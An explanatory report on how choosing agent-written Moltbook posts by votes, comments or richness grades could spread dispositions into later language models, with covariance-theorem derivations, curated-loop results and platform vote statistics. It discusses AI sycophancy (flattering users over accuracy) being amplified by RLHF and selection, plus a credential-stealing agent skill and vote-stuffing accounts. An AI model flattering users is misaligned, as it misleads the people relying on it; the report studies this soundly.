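# What selecting agent-written text by engagement would reward in future AI models

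## Agent-written discussions and the scores used to select from them

A large language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, most of which its developer gathers from the public web. Some of that text now comes from other language models. An agent is a language model set up to act over many steps with some independence, for example by posting and voting on a website. Since January 2026, agents have had their own large public forum, Moltbook. A developer who collects text from such a forum rarely wants all of it, and can conveniently decide what to keep using the forum's own numbers, such as upvotes and comment counts. A number used this way is a selection score.

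When developers choose a score, they also choose, perhaps unintentionally, what kind of writing the next model imitates. If flattering posts get more votes than blunt ones, a model trained on the top-voted posts sees more flattery. The question is which dispositions (stable tendencies in a model's behavior, such as agreeing with users, hedging or fabricating) would become more common in later models if developers selected agent-written text this way.

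### Moltbook

Matt Schlicht, an AI entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. Huamani reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (2026) that Schlicht and his own agent coded the site as a place for bots to spend their spare time. Many agents on the site use OpenClaw, an open-source framework that runs on the user's own computer. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that an agent's underlying model may be Claude, GPT or Gemini. The owner shapes the agent through a few plain text files.

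*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent joins the site. The owner sends the agent a link to a file of instructions. The agent follows them to register an account and returns a claim link, and the owner confirms ownership with a tweet. The instructions also add a periodic task, which is to fetch a page from Moltbook every four hours or more and do what it says, so the agent keeps coming back whether or not it has anything to post.

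The site copies Reddit's design. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) describes how an agent writes a post in a topic forum called a submolt, and other agents upvote it, downvote it or reply. Agents can also reply to replies, so the comments under a post form a tree. The votes are combined into a score for the post, and approval from other agents adds to the author's karma, a running measure of reputation. The feed can rank posts by score. Early votes then move a post up the feed, where more agents see it and some of them vote for it too, which complicates using the score as a measure of quality.

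The votes may be a poor measure of the agents' own judgement. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study from 10a Labs, notes that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that people can get past the site's CAPTCHA and post by script. The security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million registered agents. One of its researchers told Huamani that he had directed his agent to register a million accounts. Upvotes from a thousand Moltbook accounts may therefore reflect far fewer separate judgements.

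By 6 October 2026 De Marzo and colleagues had collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented at least once. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%, although the site was still gaining roughly 10,000 posts a day in the autumn. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers the first three weeks, including a day when a wave of spam brought 57,113 posts, 89% of which the platform later deleted. The average post drew 31.7 comments in the first eleven days and 1.7 by mid-February. In March Meta announced that it was buying the site and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). Meta still owns Moltbook, and the site is still running.

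Moltbook's vote counts are public. Its API, the interface through which programs read the site, supplies upvotes, downvotes, score, comment count and the author's karma with each post, according to Ting (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) uses 3.25 million posts, with their votes, collected through the API up to the end of July. Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, describe a collector that checks the site for new posts every two minutes, and they offer the results for download under the permissive MIT licence. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, offer a smaller downloadable dataset with personal information masked, which they also used to fine-tune a model.

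| Public dataset | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Vote data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January to 6 October, still growing | 4.19 million | 19.6 million | Upvotes and downvotes |
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January to 14 April, later releases exist | 2.62 million | 1.21 million | Score of each post and comment, karma of each agent |
| Brach and colleagues | 27 January to 7 February | 232,000 | 2.2 million | Vote counts of each post |

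These posts are poor raw material. In the Observatory Archive, 14.3% of posts share both author and title with another post, and 64.1% match word patterns for cryptocurrency. Votes are also scarce. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), which uses a later release of the archive, reports a median score of 0 and a range from −15 to 8,014, so a developer who required even one net upvote would discard at least half of the posts.

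### From web page to model

A post reaches a model in stages. First, a program called a crawler follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes such crawls, and large developers also run their own. Filtering software then strips out menus and code, discards duplicates and pages in unwanted languages, and often grades each remaining document for quality so that the developer can keep those above a cutoff. Brach and colleagues remark that corpora scraped from the web routinely include social media with no check on who or what wrote it.

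The surviving text goes into pretraining. For each position in a passage the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which shrinks as the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next. Nothing in the formula separates a true sentence from a false one, or a sincere post from a parody. Continual pretraining applies the same procedure to an existing model with new raw text.

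Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on a smaller, selected dataset, often of requests paired with good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare two answers to the same request, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which answer they prefer. The reward model usually gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

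Developers can use a selection score to filter training text, either as a cutoff or as a weight that makes high-scoring documents appear more often. They can also use it to choose fine-tuning examples, or to build comparisons for a reward model, with the higher-voted of two replies standing in for a rater's choice. This last use has by far the strongest effect. Filtering only changes which existing texts the model sees, whereas a reward model built on votes trains the assistant to raise predicted votes, and the assistant may find ways of doing so that no post in the corpus used.

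Votes can affect which posts a developer collects, even if the developer never looks at them. A crawler that starts from a front page sorted by score reaches popular posts first, and it misses posts that the site has already deleted. Brach and colleagues paged through Moltbook's "Top", "New" and "Discussed" feeds until each ran out, which avoids most of this bias. A general crawler with a limited budget for each site may stop much sooner.

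### Three scores on one thread

Chen and colleagues reproduce part of a launch-period post warning of a "supply chain attack". Its author reports that another agent scanned all 286 skills (add-ons for OpenClaw agents) in a public marketplace and found one that posed as a weather tool and stole login credentials. The post had 4,936 upvotes and 112,796 comments.

*Engagement* counts views, likes, comments and shares, even when the reaction is hostile. The Observatory Archive has no field for views or shares, so the simplest engagement score here is the sum of upvotes and comments, which is 117,732. Comments make up 96% of that sum and are easy to manufacture. De Marzo and colleagues found that spam bots had flooded 33,578 posts, 0.8% of the total, with repetitive replies. Those posts held about half of all the comments in the crawl. The number of distinct commenters would be a sounder measure.

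A *peer vote* is an upvote or downvote that one agent casts on another agent's text, and the natural score is upvotes minus downvotes. Only 0.31% of the 13.5 million votes that De Marzo and colleagues examined were downvotes. At that rate, the security post would have about 15 downvotes and a net score near 4,920. The score is therefore in effect a count of upvotes, and it separates popular posts from ignored ones far better than it separates ignored posts from bad ones. It also differs from engagement. Average upvotes rise with the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, so a discussion with ten times as many comments has, on average, only about six times the upvotes.

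*Perceived richness* is a rater's impression that a text is deep, nuanced or interesting, formed without checking its claims. Moltbook has no score for this, so a developer would have to produce one, for instance by asking several raters to grade a post from 1 to 10 and averaging their grades. The security post might score well because of its exact figures and technical vocabulary, and whether the scan ever took place would not affect the grade. Model raters, meaning language models that vote on, rank or grade text, make this inexpensive. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to sort 44,376 posts by topic and toxicity in *Moltbook Dataset with Annotations*, and grading posts for depth would need little more than a different prompt.

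Raw counts also depend heavily on timing. An agent's account of its self-improvement loop, posted in mid-February, had 24 upvotes and 26 comments when Chen and colleagues recorded it. The post may have been duller, but most of the audience had also left by then. A single cutoff for the whole corpus would favour posts from the launch weeks regardless of their content. A developer could correct for this by ranking each post only against others from the same week.

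### Votes as a measure of quality before Moltbook

Developers were using forum votes to choose training text well before agents had a forum. In 2019 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, on WebText, a corpus of about eight million documents after cleaning. They collected pages linked from Reddit if the link had earned at least three karma, which they treated as a rough sign that people had found it interesting, educational or just funny. The cutoff was low, so it mainly removed links that nobody had cared for. Reddit users were also voting on links to text that usually came from someone with no stake in Reddit, whereas votes on Moltbook go directly to the text that a developer would train on.

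Those votes soon affected the selection of pages that Reddit users had not linked. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise Common Crawl pages that resembled WebText and other trusted collections, and used it to filter the crawl.

Votes have also served as preference labels. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues released in 2023, contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums, each pair replying to the same post. Older comments gather votes simply because they are visible for longer, so the researchers counted a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and still scored higher. This rule removes one advantage of exposure, but it doesn't explain why people voted as they did.

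More recent open datasets still use such signals. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline, a 2024 pretraining corpus, was trained partly on high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, which served as examples of good text. For FineWeb-Edu, from the same year, Hugging Face had a Llama 3 model grade several hundred thousand web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier on those grades to score the rest. This method is similar to a richness score but measures something narrower. The leading commercial developers publish few details of their filters, but Google and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 for access to Reddit's data.

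There is less public evidence about agent platforms. Moltbook's posts are open to crawlers, researchers have packaged them for download, and Meta, which owns the site, trains its own language models. The parts of Meta's statement on the purchase that Fortune quoted are about agents that work for people and businesses, and do not mention training. This evidence shows that the text is available, but not whether any developer has trained a released model on it or filtered it by votes, so the question is which dispositions would spread if a developer did both.

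### What a prediction needs

Selection by votes will make later models more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with or flatter a reader at the expense of accuracy) only if the votes favour sycophantic text. The score gap measures whether they do. It is the average score of texts that show the trait minus the average score of texts that do not. If 10% of all posts flatter the reader but 20% of the posts above the cutoff do, selection has doubled the share of flattering posts. Researchers can establish this much by observing a platform, provided that they measure sycophancy itself. *When Agents Talk* found that philosophical and identity-themed posts drew unusually high engagement, but that finding is about topics, and a model can discuss its identity in a flattering or a blunt way.

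Training must then pass the trait on, which depends partly on how much of the training data comes from Moltbook. Brach and colleagues counted 23.2 million tokens in their 232,000 posts, about 100 per post, and an average of 252 characters per comment. If those averages hold for the whole crawl by De Marzo and colleagues, all of Moltbook comes to less than two billion tokens. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Moltbook would be roughly one ten-thousandth of that amount. Doubling the share of flattery in such a small part of the data might have no detectable effect. But the same posts could make up most of a fine-tuning set of several thousand examples.

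Finally, the trait must survive later training. A model that learned insults or spam from a forum would probably lose them in RLHF, because raters mark such answers down. Flattery would be harder to remove, because a reward model trained on the choices of people who enjoy agreement would score it higher, and RLHF could then strengthen a tendency that selection by votes had introduced.

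## Theory: how selecting by a score changes the next model

A developer who selects posts by a score gives each post a weight. A cutoff gives weight 1 to the posts above it and 0 to the rest, while a vote-weighted sample gives each post a weight equal to its votes. The developer can then use simple arithmetic to work out which traits become more common in the selected text. Predicting what happens over several generations of models is harder and depends on assumptions that may well not hold on a forum of agents.

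### The covariance theorem

Let g(x) be 1 if post x has some trait, such as flattering the reader, and 0 if it does not. Let w(x) be the post's weight, and let E stand for an average over the whole corpus. The trait's share of the corpus is E[g], and its share of the selected text is E[g·w] / E[w]. Subtracting the first from the second gives

change in share = Cov(g, w) / E[w],

where Cov(g, w) = E[g·w] − E[g]·E[w] is the covariance, which is positive if posts with the trait tend to have above-average weights. Since E[w] is positive, selection makes a trait more common exactly when the trait covaries with the weight. The raters don't have to notice the trait. If they reward long posts, and flattering posts happen to be long, flattery spreads.

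This expression is one part of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) stresses that the covariance describes only the part of evolutionary change due to selection. The rest comes from differences between parents and offspring, which here means any mismatch between the selected text and what the next model writes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved three versions of the result for language models. RLHF doesn't involve filtering a corpus, but its ideal outcome is also a reweighting. The goal is to maximise the model's average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The exact solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β, the optimisation pressure,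 is the inverse of the penalty's strength. Theorem 1 is the formula above with w = e^(βr).

Theorem 2 covers weak selection pressure. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change in share is roughly β·Cov(g, r), and the raw score is enough to predict its direction. Theorem 3 covers best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and only the highest-scoring one is kept. The chance that the other N − 1 answers all score lower than a given answer is U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than it. The change in share is N·Cov(g, U^(N−1)). A developer who keeps only the most upvoted post from every batch of N is applying best-of-N selection to a forum.

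The formula is easier to use when it compares two groups. Let p be the trait's share, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights of posts with and without the trait. The selected share is

p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀),

and subtracting p leaves

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E[w].

If the weight is the score itself, m₁ − m₀ is the score gap. With a cutoff, m₁ and m₀ are the fractions of each group that pass it.

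The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the posts have the trait, and it approaches zero when almost all or almost none do. Shapira and colleagues point out that selection has almost no effect on a model that is sure of its facts regardless of what the user believes, because nearly all its answers are of one kind. A rare trait can still grow quickly in relative terms. If m₁ is 1.65 times m₀, a trait found in 1% of posts rises only to 1.6%, but that is a 64% increase, and the next round can produce a similar percentage increase.

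All of this is an identity. It holds for any set of weights, including ones that come from bought votes or luck.

### Strong selection and extreme scores

Under strong selection, a type of post can become less common even if its average score is higher. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, which the following numbers illustrate. Suppose that 20% of posts flatter the reader and that each of these scores 1. The rest are blunt, and 99 in 100 of them score 0, while one in 100 is a hit that scores 10. Flattery has the higher average, 1 against 0.1, and weak selection favours it. With a selection strength of β = 0.1, its share rises from 20% to 21.4%. With β = 1, its share falls to 0.3%, because each blunt hit gets a weight of e^10, about 22,000, and these few posts receive nearly all the weight.

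The same reversal occurs with best-of-N selection, even though it uses only ranks and so ignores the size of a hit. Keeping the better of two posts raises the share of flattering posts from 20% to 36%, but keeping the best of 500 cuts it to about 2%, because a batch that large nearly always contains a blunt post that is a hit.

Moltbook's scores are very lopsided, with a median of 0 and a maximum in the thousands. The few posts that a strict filter would keep may therefore have different traits from a typical upvoted post. A gap in average scores is reliable only when selection is mild, so a developer should compare pass rates at the cutoff in use.

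When votes serve as comparisons for a reward model, a trait can win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. Suppose that nine in ten flattering replies each beat a blunt reply 60% of the time, while the tenth is so grovelling that it wins only 1% of the time. Flattery then wins 54% of all comparisons. But the usual reward model converts each win rate into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. These average about −0.09 because the grovelling reply's heavy losses outweigh the other replies' narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any average win rate short of 100%.

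They also tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the effect of best-of-N selection. They split prompts containing a user's mistaken belief by whether a reward model gave higher average scores to agreeing answers or to correcting ones. As N grew, agreement became more common on the first set of prompts and less common on the second. They had measured the gaps on answers from a different model, so the sign predicted the effect across models. This is good evidence about selection, but they did not train a new model on the selected answers.

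### The curated loop

A developer may repeat the process in which a model writes, raters select, and the next model trains on the selection. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues worked out the effect of this repetition in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), with image generators in mind. For example, Midjourney shows a user four images for each request, the user picks one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images.

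In their model, each choice starts with K samples x₁, …, x_K from the current model. A rater picks one of them with probability

P(pick x_k) = e^(r(x_k)) / (e^(r(x₁)) + … + e^(r(x_K))).

With K = 2 this is the same rule that reward models use for pairs of answers. The next model then trains on the picks alone. If it fits them perfectly, its probability of producing x is

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)·H(x),

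where H(x) is K times the average chance that x wins against K − 1 random rivals. Since no chance exceeds 1, H(x) can't exceed K, so a text's share can at most double in a round of pairwise choices. As K grows, the sum over the rivals settles near its average, and the update becomes

p_{t+1}(x) ∝ p_t(x)·e^(r(x)).

After t rounds the model is proportional to p₀(x)·e^(t·r(x)), which is the RLHF solution with β = t, or a penalty of 1/t. Five rounds of training on popular text therefore have the same effect as one RLHF run that uses popularity as the reward and a penalty of 1/5, even though nobody builds a reward model and the developer never has to see the texts that weren't selected.

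Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest score that the initial model can reach. The average can never pass e^(r*), so the gains must shrink to nothing, and the variance has to vanish with them. Eventually the model writes only top-scoring text. If several kinds of text tie for the top score, they keep the proportions they had in the initial model, and everything else disappears.

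The researchers tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In each round, a model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 selected ones. When the score was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the model produced almost only aeroplanes after ten rounds. In a second run, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever category it thought most likely. This rule favours no category by design, but the categories' shares still became more unequal with each round, because the classifier is more confident about some categories than others. A richness score could similarly skew text towards whichever dispositions happen to go with sounding deep.

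### A worked example

Suppose 20% of posts have a trait that adds 0.5 to a post's score. In a direct comparison, a post with the trait beats one without it 62% of the time, a fairly mild preference. When raters choose among many posts, each round multiplies the odds of the trait (its share divided by the remaining share) by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The odds start at 0.25, so one round raises them to 0.41, a share of 29%.

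With pairwise choice, the update is p′ = p·(1 + 0.245·(1 − p)), where 0.245 is twice the 62.2% win rate, minus 1. This update is slower but reaches the same end point.

| Selection rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among many | 29% | 40% | 53% | 65% | 75% | 100% |
| Choice between two | 24% | 28% | 33% | 39% | 45% | 100% |
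| Choice among many, half reference data | 25% | 27% | 29% | 30% | 31% | 32% |

A low starting share delays the outcome but doesn't prevent it. When selection picks from many candidates, a trait that starts at 1% passes 50% in the tenth round.

The last row of the table adds reference data, which is text from outside the loop. The trait's share of this text stays at 20%, so adding it each round pulls the overall share back toward 20%. The overall share settles at 31.6%, where this pull balances the selection. If reference data is only a tenth of the mix, the share settles at about 80%.

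The amount of reference data needed to prove that the loop settles depends on K. Ferbach and colleagues showed that the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if that data makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the mix. That is over half for pairwise choice and over 90% for choice among ten. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved that the loop converges to a single end point under the same condition. They left open whether it converges with less reference data. For very large K the requirement is much weaker, and any positive amount of reference data is enough for the example here.

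Many developers would filter a corpus only once, with a hard cutoff. The result then depends on how widely scores vary within each group, as well as on the gap between the groups' averages. Suppose that scores in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the trait still adds 0.5. If the developer keeps the top 10% of posts, 18.2% of the posts with the trait pass and 8.0% of the others do, so the trait's share rises from 20% to 36%. If the developer keeps only the top 1%, posts with the trait are 3.6 times as likely to pass as the others, and the trait's share rises to 48%, which is higher than after two rounds of choice among many.

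### What the next model actually learns

These projections assume that each model reproduces its training text perfectly, which real models don't do. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, ran a curated loop with GPT-2, fine-tuning it on news stories from four categories. The model's output was uneven even when the training stories were spread evenly over the categories. World news reached only about 37.5% of the level the theory predicts. To keep world news at 15% of the output, they had to set the target in their calculation at 40%, and they got 14%.

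That error is larger than any single step in the table, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The directions of change are more reliable. When raters initially preferred sports and the loop had no reference data, sports rose to more than 90% of GPT-2's output within ten rounds. One image model in the same study learned more slowly than another because its pictures became blurry and the classifier labeled them with less confidence, but it shifted in the same direction. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and a larger model may reproduce its training mix more faithfully.

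The loop in the theory also has only one model, but Claude, GPT and Gemini models all write on Moltbook, and any of their developers could train on the text there. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train partly on each other's output, each with its own raters. Curating one model more heavily doesn't always help even that model, because its training data includes text selected for the other model's raters, and because changes to it also change the other model's output, which it then trains on. In the paper's simplest simulation, curating the first model more heavily improved both models when they were loosely connected, but when the connection was strong, it improved the first and made the second worse by its own raters' standards.

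The covariance theorem still applies to each developer's selection, but one developer's score gap no longer determines where the whole system ends up. A developer who filters out flattery may get it back through text that other models wrote. *The Alignment Game* (2025) examines a similar issue for a single model with two sets of curators, its owner and the public. It finds that small differences between their preferences can redirect the long-run outcome, and that whoever selects first has an advantage.

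### Scores that change

In the basic loop, a text's score never changes. Wei and colleagues instead let raters' tastes drift. They describe each text by a list of features, and it scores well if those features match what raters currently like. After every round, tastes move a small step towards the new model's average output. People's tastes may change in this way after they read a lot of machine-written text. Agents' tastes could change more abruptly, since their owners can switch them to a newer model, which may have been trained on the forum.

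Without reference data, almost any kind of text can take over. Once a type of text is common enough and raters like it well enough, its share and its ratings raise each other until no other type is left. The researchers call this winner lock-in. In their main experiment, aeroplanes went from about 10% of generated images to over 95% in 20 rounds when raters initially liked them, and cats took over when raters initially liked cats. When raters' tastes drifted faster, the takeover was slower at first, because raters quickly came to like the varied output and no longer strongly preferred anything in it.

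A score gap measured today could understate a trait's later growth if raters come to like the trait more as they see it more often. The main version of this model leaves out boredom, which would have the opposite effect. If raters tired of flattery as it became common, the gap would shrink, and flattery could level off without any reference data.

Wei and colleagues also prove that with enough reference data the loop has only one end point, whatever the initial tastes. When raters choose no more sharply than in the basic rule, the proof applies only if curated text makes up less than about 0.3% of the mix. The experiments used 10% curated images and much choosier raters, yet the categories stayed close to even for all 20 rounds, and it made little difference which one raters had liked at the start.

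Zhao and colleagues show that without reference data the loop's end point is unstable, because a tiny change in scores can decide which text scores highest and eventually takes over completely. Over the few model generations that anyone can plan for, however, large and steady score gaps matter far more than small ones. A trait that adds 0.01 to the score would grow from a 20% share to only 20.8% in five rounds of selection among many candidates, and would need about 140 rounds to reach one half.

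### Votes that are not independent

Raters disagree, and the simplest way to allow for this is to add random noise to each score. Zhao and colleagues found that when raters choose among many texts, the weight of a text becomes

Q(x) = e^(r(x)) · E[e^(ε(x))],

where ε(x) is the noise in its score. If the noise is alike for all texts, the second factor cancels. If some texts divide opinion more than others, it doesn't. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the factor is e^0.5, which is exactly the advantage that the trait had in the worked example. A post that half the raters love and half dislike can therefore spread as fast as one that everybody likes slightly better than average. With many candidates on offer, the winner is often a text that the current rater happens to love. The bonus disappears in pairwise choice between texts with equal average scores, because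 each is then equally likely to win. A developer who wanted to avoid rewarding divisive posts could use comparisons of two.

Some voters may also be working against the rest. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, considered a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. If a fraction φ of the choices are malicious, the honest choices still push the honest raters' average score up, while the malicious ones add a term proportional to φ times the covariance between the two groups' scores. The loop still ends up where honest raters would take it if that covariance is positive, but this is not guaranteed if it is negative, even when real data is added. Without real data, the honest raters' average score is certain to fall in any round where the covariance is negative enough to outweigh the honest choices. With real data,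 the proof gives only a lower limit, so the model could get worse for honest raters, but the proof does not show that it must.

The easiest trait to promote is one that honest voters don't care about. Suppose that 90% of choices are indifferent to a trait and the other 10% favour it by 3 points, again among many candidates. The indifferent choices leave the trait's share unchanged, so they don't counteract the other 10%. The trait goes from 20% to 26% in the first round and to 49% by the fifth, slightly higher than it reached in pairwise choice when every rater mildly preferred it. On Moltbook, where one person can run many accounts, very few people might control a tenth of the votes.

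Honest votes on a forum also depend on each other, because early upvotes give a post more exposure. If chance decides which posts get early upvotes, the trait gains no systematic advantage, but most of the weight ends up on a small number of posts. If the weighted sample is equivalent to only 100 separate posts, a trait with a true share of 20% would typically have a sample share about 4 percentage points too high or too low by chance, which is nearly half the size of the first step in the worked example. If posts with the trait tend to attract the earliest votes, perhaps because a few very active agents like them, the feed will turn that small preference into a much larger gap in the final scores.

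## Observation: what agents vote up and discuss on their own platforms

The theory predicts how selection spreads a trait once posts with that trait score higher. Moltbook's records show which posts agents vote up. Researchers have compared those votes with topic, length, author and toxicity, but hardly ever with a disposition as specific as sycophancy, so the evidence on dispositions is mostly indirect.

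### Few posts receive votes

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) counted the votes on 1.31 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March. The average post had 2.4 upvotes, but 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments had none. A developer could therefore use votes to choose among posts, but hardly among comments, which make up most of the platform's text.

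Upvotes were even more lopsided at the start. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites an early analysis by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts held 96.64% of all upvotes. For the longer sample, Zerhoudi and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of about 0.78 for upvotes per post, where 0 means that all posts have equally many and a value near 1 means that one post has them all. This coefficient can't be smaller than the top 10%'s share minus 0.1, so the top 10% of posts in that sample held at most about 88% of upvotes.

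Downvotes are very rare. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes and 3.16 million upvotes on posts, and found only 1,084 comments with any downvotes. They report that downvotes usually make up 10–20% of votes on Reddit. In the eight-month crawl by De Marzo and colleagues, only 1.3% of the posts with a comment had a downvote.

### Votes and comments favour different posts

On Moltbook, average upvotes grow more slowly than comments, as the number of comments to the power of 0.79, whereas on Reddit they grow roughly in proportion to comments. De Marzo and colleagues tested four possible explanations: hidden downvotes, the author's standing, votes that stop arriving before comments do, and arguments that attract replies without approval. None explains the pattern. For example, posts received 99.4% of their three-day upvotes and 98.3% of their three-day comments within 24 hours, so the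 difference in timing is too small to explain it.

Comments and upvotes rank posts differently because individual posts scatter widely around the curve, not because the exponent is below 1. If upvotes followed the curve exactly, both counts would rank the posts in the same order, so the same posts would pass a cutoff and only their weights would differ. Among posts with at least one comment and one upvote, the rank correlation between the two counts is 0.32. If the ranks follow a bell-curve pattern, about 23% of the posts in the top tenth by comments are also in the top tenth by upvotes, compared with 10% by chance.

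Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the platform's instructions. Until about 1 March, the checklist that agents regularly fetch from Moltbook had a step for commenting but none for upvoting. This probably explains some of the early mismatch, but it can't explain all of it, because the sublinear pattern persisted for months after Moltbook added an upvoting step.

Another weakness of comment counts is that a long thread may only mean that many automated commenters saw the post. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds of the post, and a classifier found no argumentative link between comment and post in 64.6% of cases.

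### What the long threads are about

*When Agents Talk* took 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February and kept the 4,943 usable ones with more than 50 comments. Software grouped these into 98 topics by similarity of meaning. About a quarter of the posts were about agents' own infrastructure and capabilities, such as memory, coordination and automation. Roughly 270 were about ethics, identity and consciousness, and more than 180 were about cryptocurrency and trading.

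| Topic | Posts | Average comments | Average upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory and context | 294 | 780 | 26.9 |
| Karma and platform engagement | 198 | 689 | 17.7 |
| Supply chain security | 113 | 1,540 | 51.4 |
| New member introductions | 85 | 2,140 | 3.3 |
| Agent ethics and governance | 51 | 540 | 6.2 |
| Authenticity in online spaces | 31 | 10,149 | 6.3 |
| Consciousness and subjective experience | 27 | 2,584 | 100.9 |
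| Quantum consciousness | 20 | 603 | 3.7 |
| Agents working overnight | 17 | 3,444 | 232.6 |

In the table, introductions drew far more comments than posts about memory but about an eighth of the upvotes. Selecting text by comments would therefore keep many introductions.

The averages give little support to the study's conclusion that agents favour philosophical and identity-themed posts. Posts on subjective experience averaged 100.9 upvotes, but posts on quantum consciousness averaged 3.7 and posts on ethics and governance 6.2. A single popular post can also produce a high average. If the launch-period warning about a malicious weather skill, which got 4,936 upvotes, belongs to the supply-chain group, it received about 85% of that group's upvotes, and the other 112 posts averaged about eight.

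There is also no comparison with posts that drew few comments. Memory may be a common topic in long threads only because agents often write about it, in which case selecting for long threads would not make it more common.

Wieczorek (2026), in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, made a more suitable comparison on a much smaller sample. He collected 357 posts on 25 and 26 February by searching for words such as "research" and "theory". In a regression of upvotes on topic and sentiment, holding the number of comments constant, philosophical posts received 1.58 times as many upvotes, while posts about human culture attracted less attention. The multiplier is uncertain because the sample is small and spread over ten groups of topics, and posts about science may not be typical of the platform. Still, the result is in the same direction as the larger study's.

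### Which features go with votes

| Feature | Relation to upvotes | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Author's karma | Rank correlation 0.48 | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Author's followers | Rank correlation 0.46 | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Number of comments | Rank correlation 0.32 | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Word count | Linear correlation 0.063 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Contains a link | Linear correlation 0.018 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
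| Share of comments with disagreement words | Standardised coefficient +0.035 | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Share of comments asking a question | Standardised coefficient −0.049 | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Philosophical topic | 1.58 times the upvotes | Wieczorek |

A post's upvotes correlate more strongly with its author's standing than with anything researchers have measured in its text. The correlation with the author's karma is partly circular, because karma includes upvotes on the post itself. Follower count doesn't have this problem, and its correlation is nearly as high. Agents with many followers may write better posts, or more agents may see their posts.

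In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, longer posts were more likely to get a reaction. Posts that received any comment or upvote averaged 147 words, and ignored posts averaged 34. Only 16.6% of posts with ten words or fewer got a reaction, compared with 84.8% of posts with at least 500 words. This suggests that what an agent writes does affect its votes, although Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude from the low correlations that it doesn't. A linear correlation can miss such a pattern because a few posts with thousands of upvotes dominate it.

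Much of the effect of length may come from spam. Moltbook has its own token, mbc-20, which agents claim by publishing a single line of code. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that these minting posts made up 57.2% of about a million posts from the platform's first month, including 356,389 on 9 February alone. Length distinguishes these posts from ordinary prose very well, but it may not indicate how good the prose is. No one has reported the same comparison with the minting posts removed.

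### Harmful posts and disagreement

*When Agents Talk* classified 18.3% of its posts as harmful: 12.9% as manipulative, 3.7% as toxic, 1.5% as malicious, and a few without a specific label. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 27.6% of a filtered set of 2.5 million posts and comments as harmful. The ten authors with the most harmful items in that set had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that votes do not penalise unsafe behavior.

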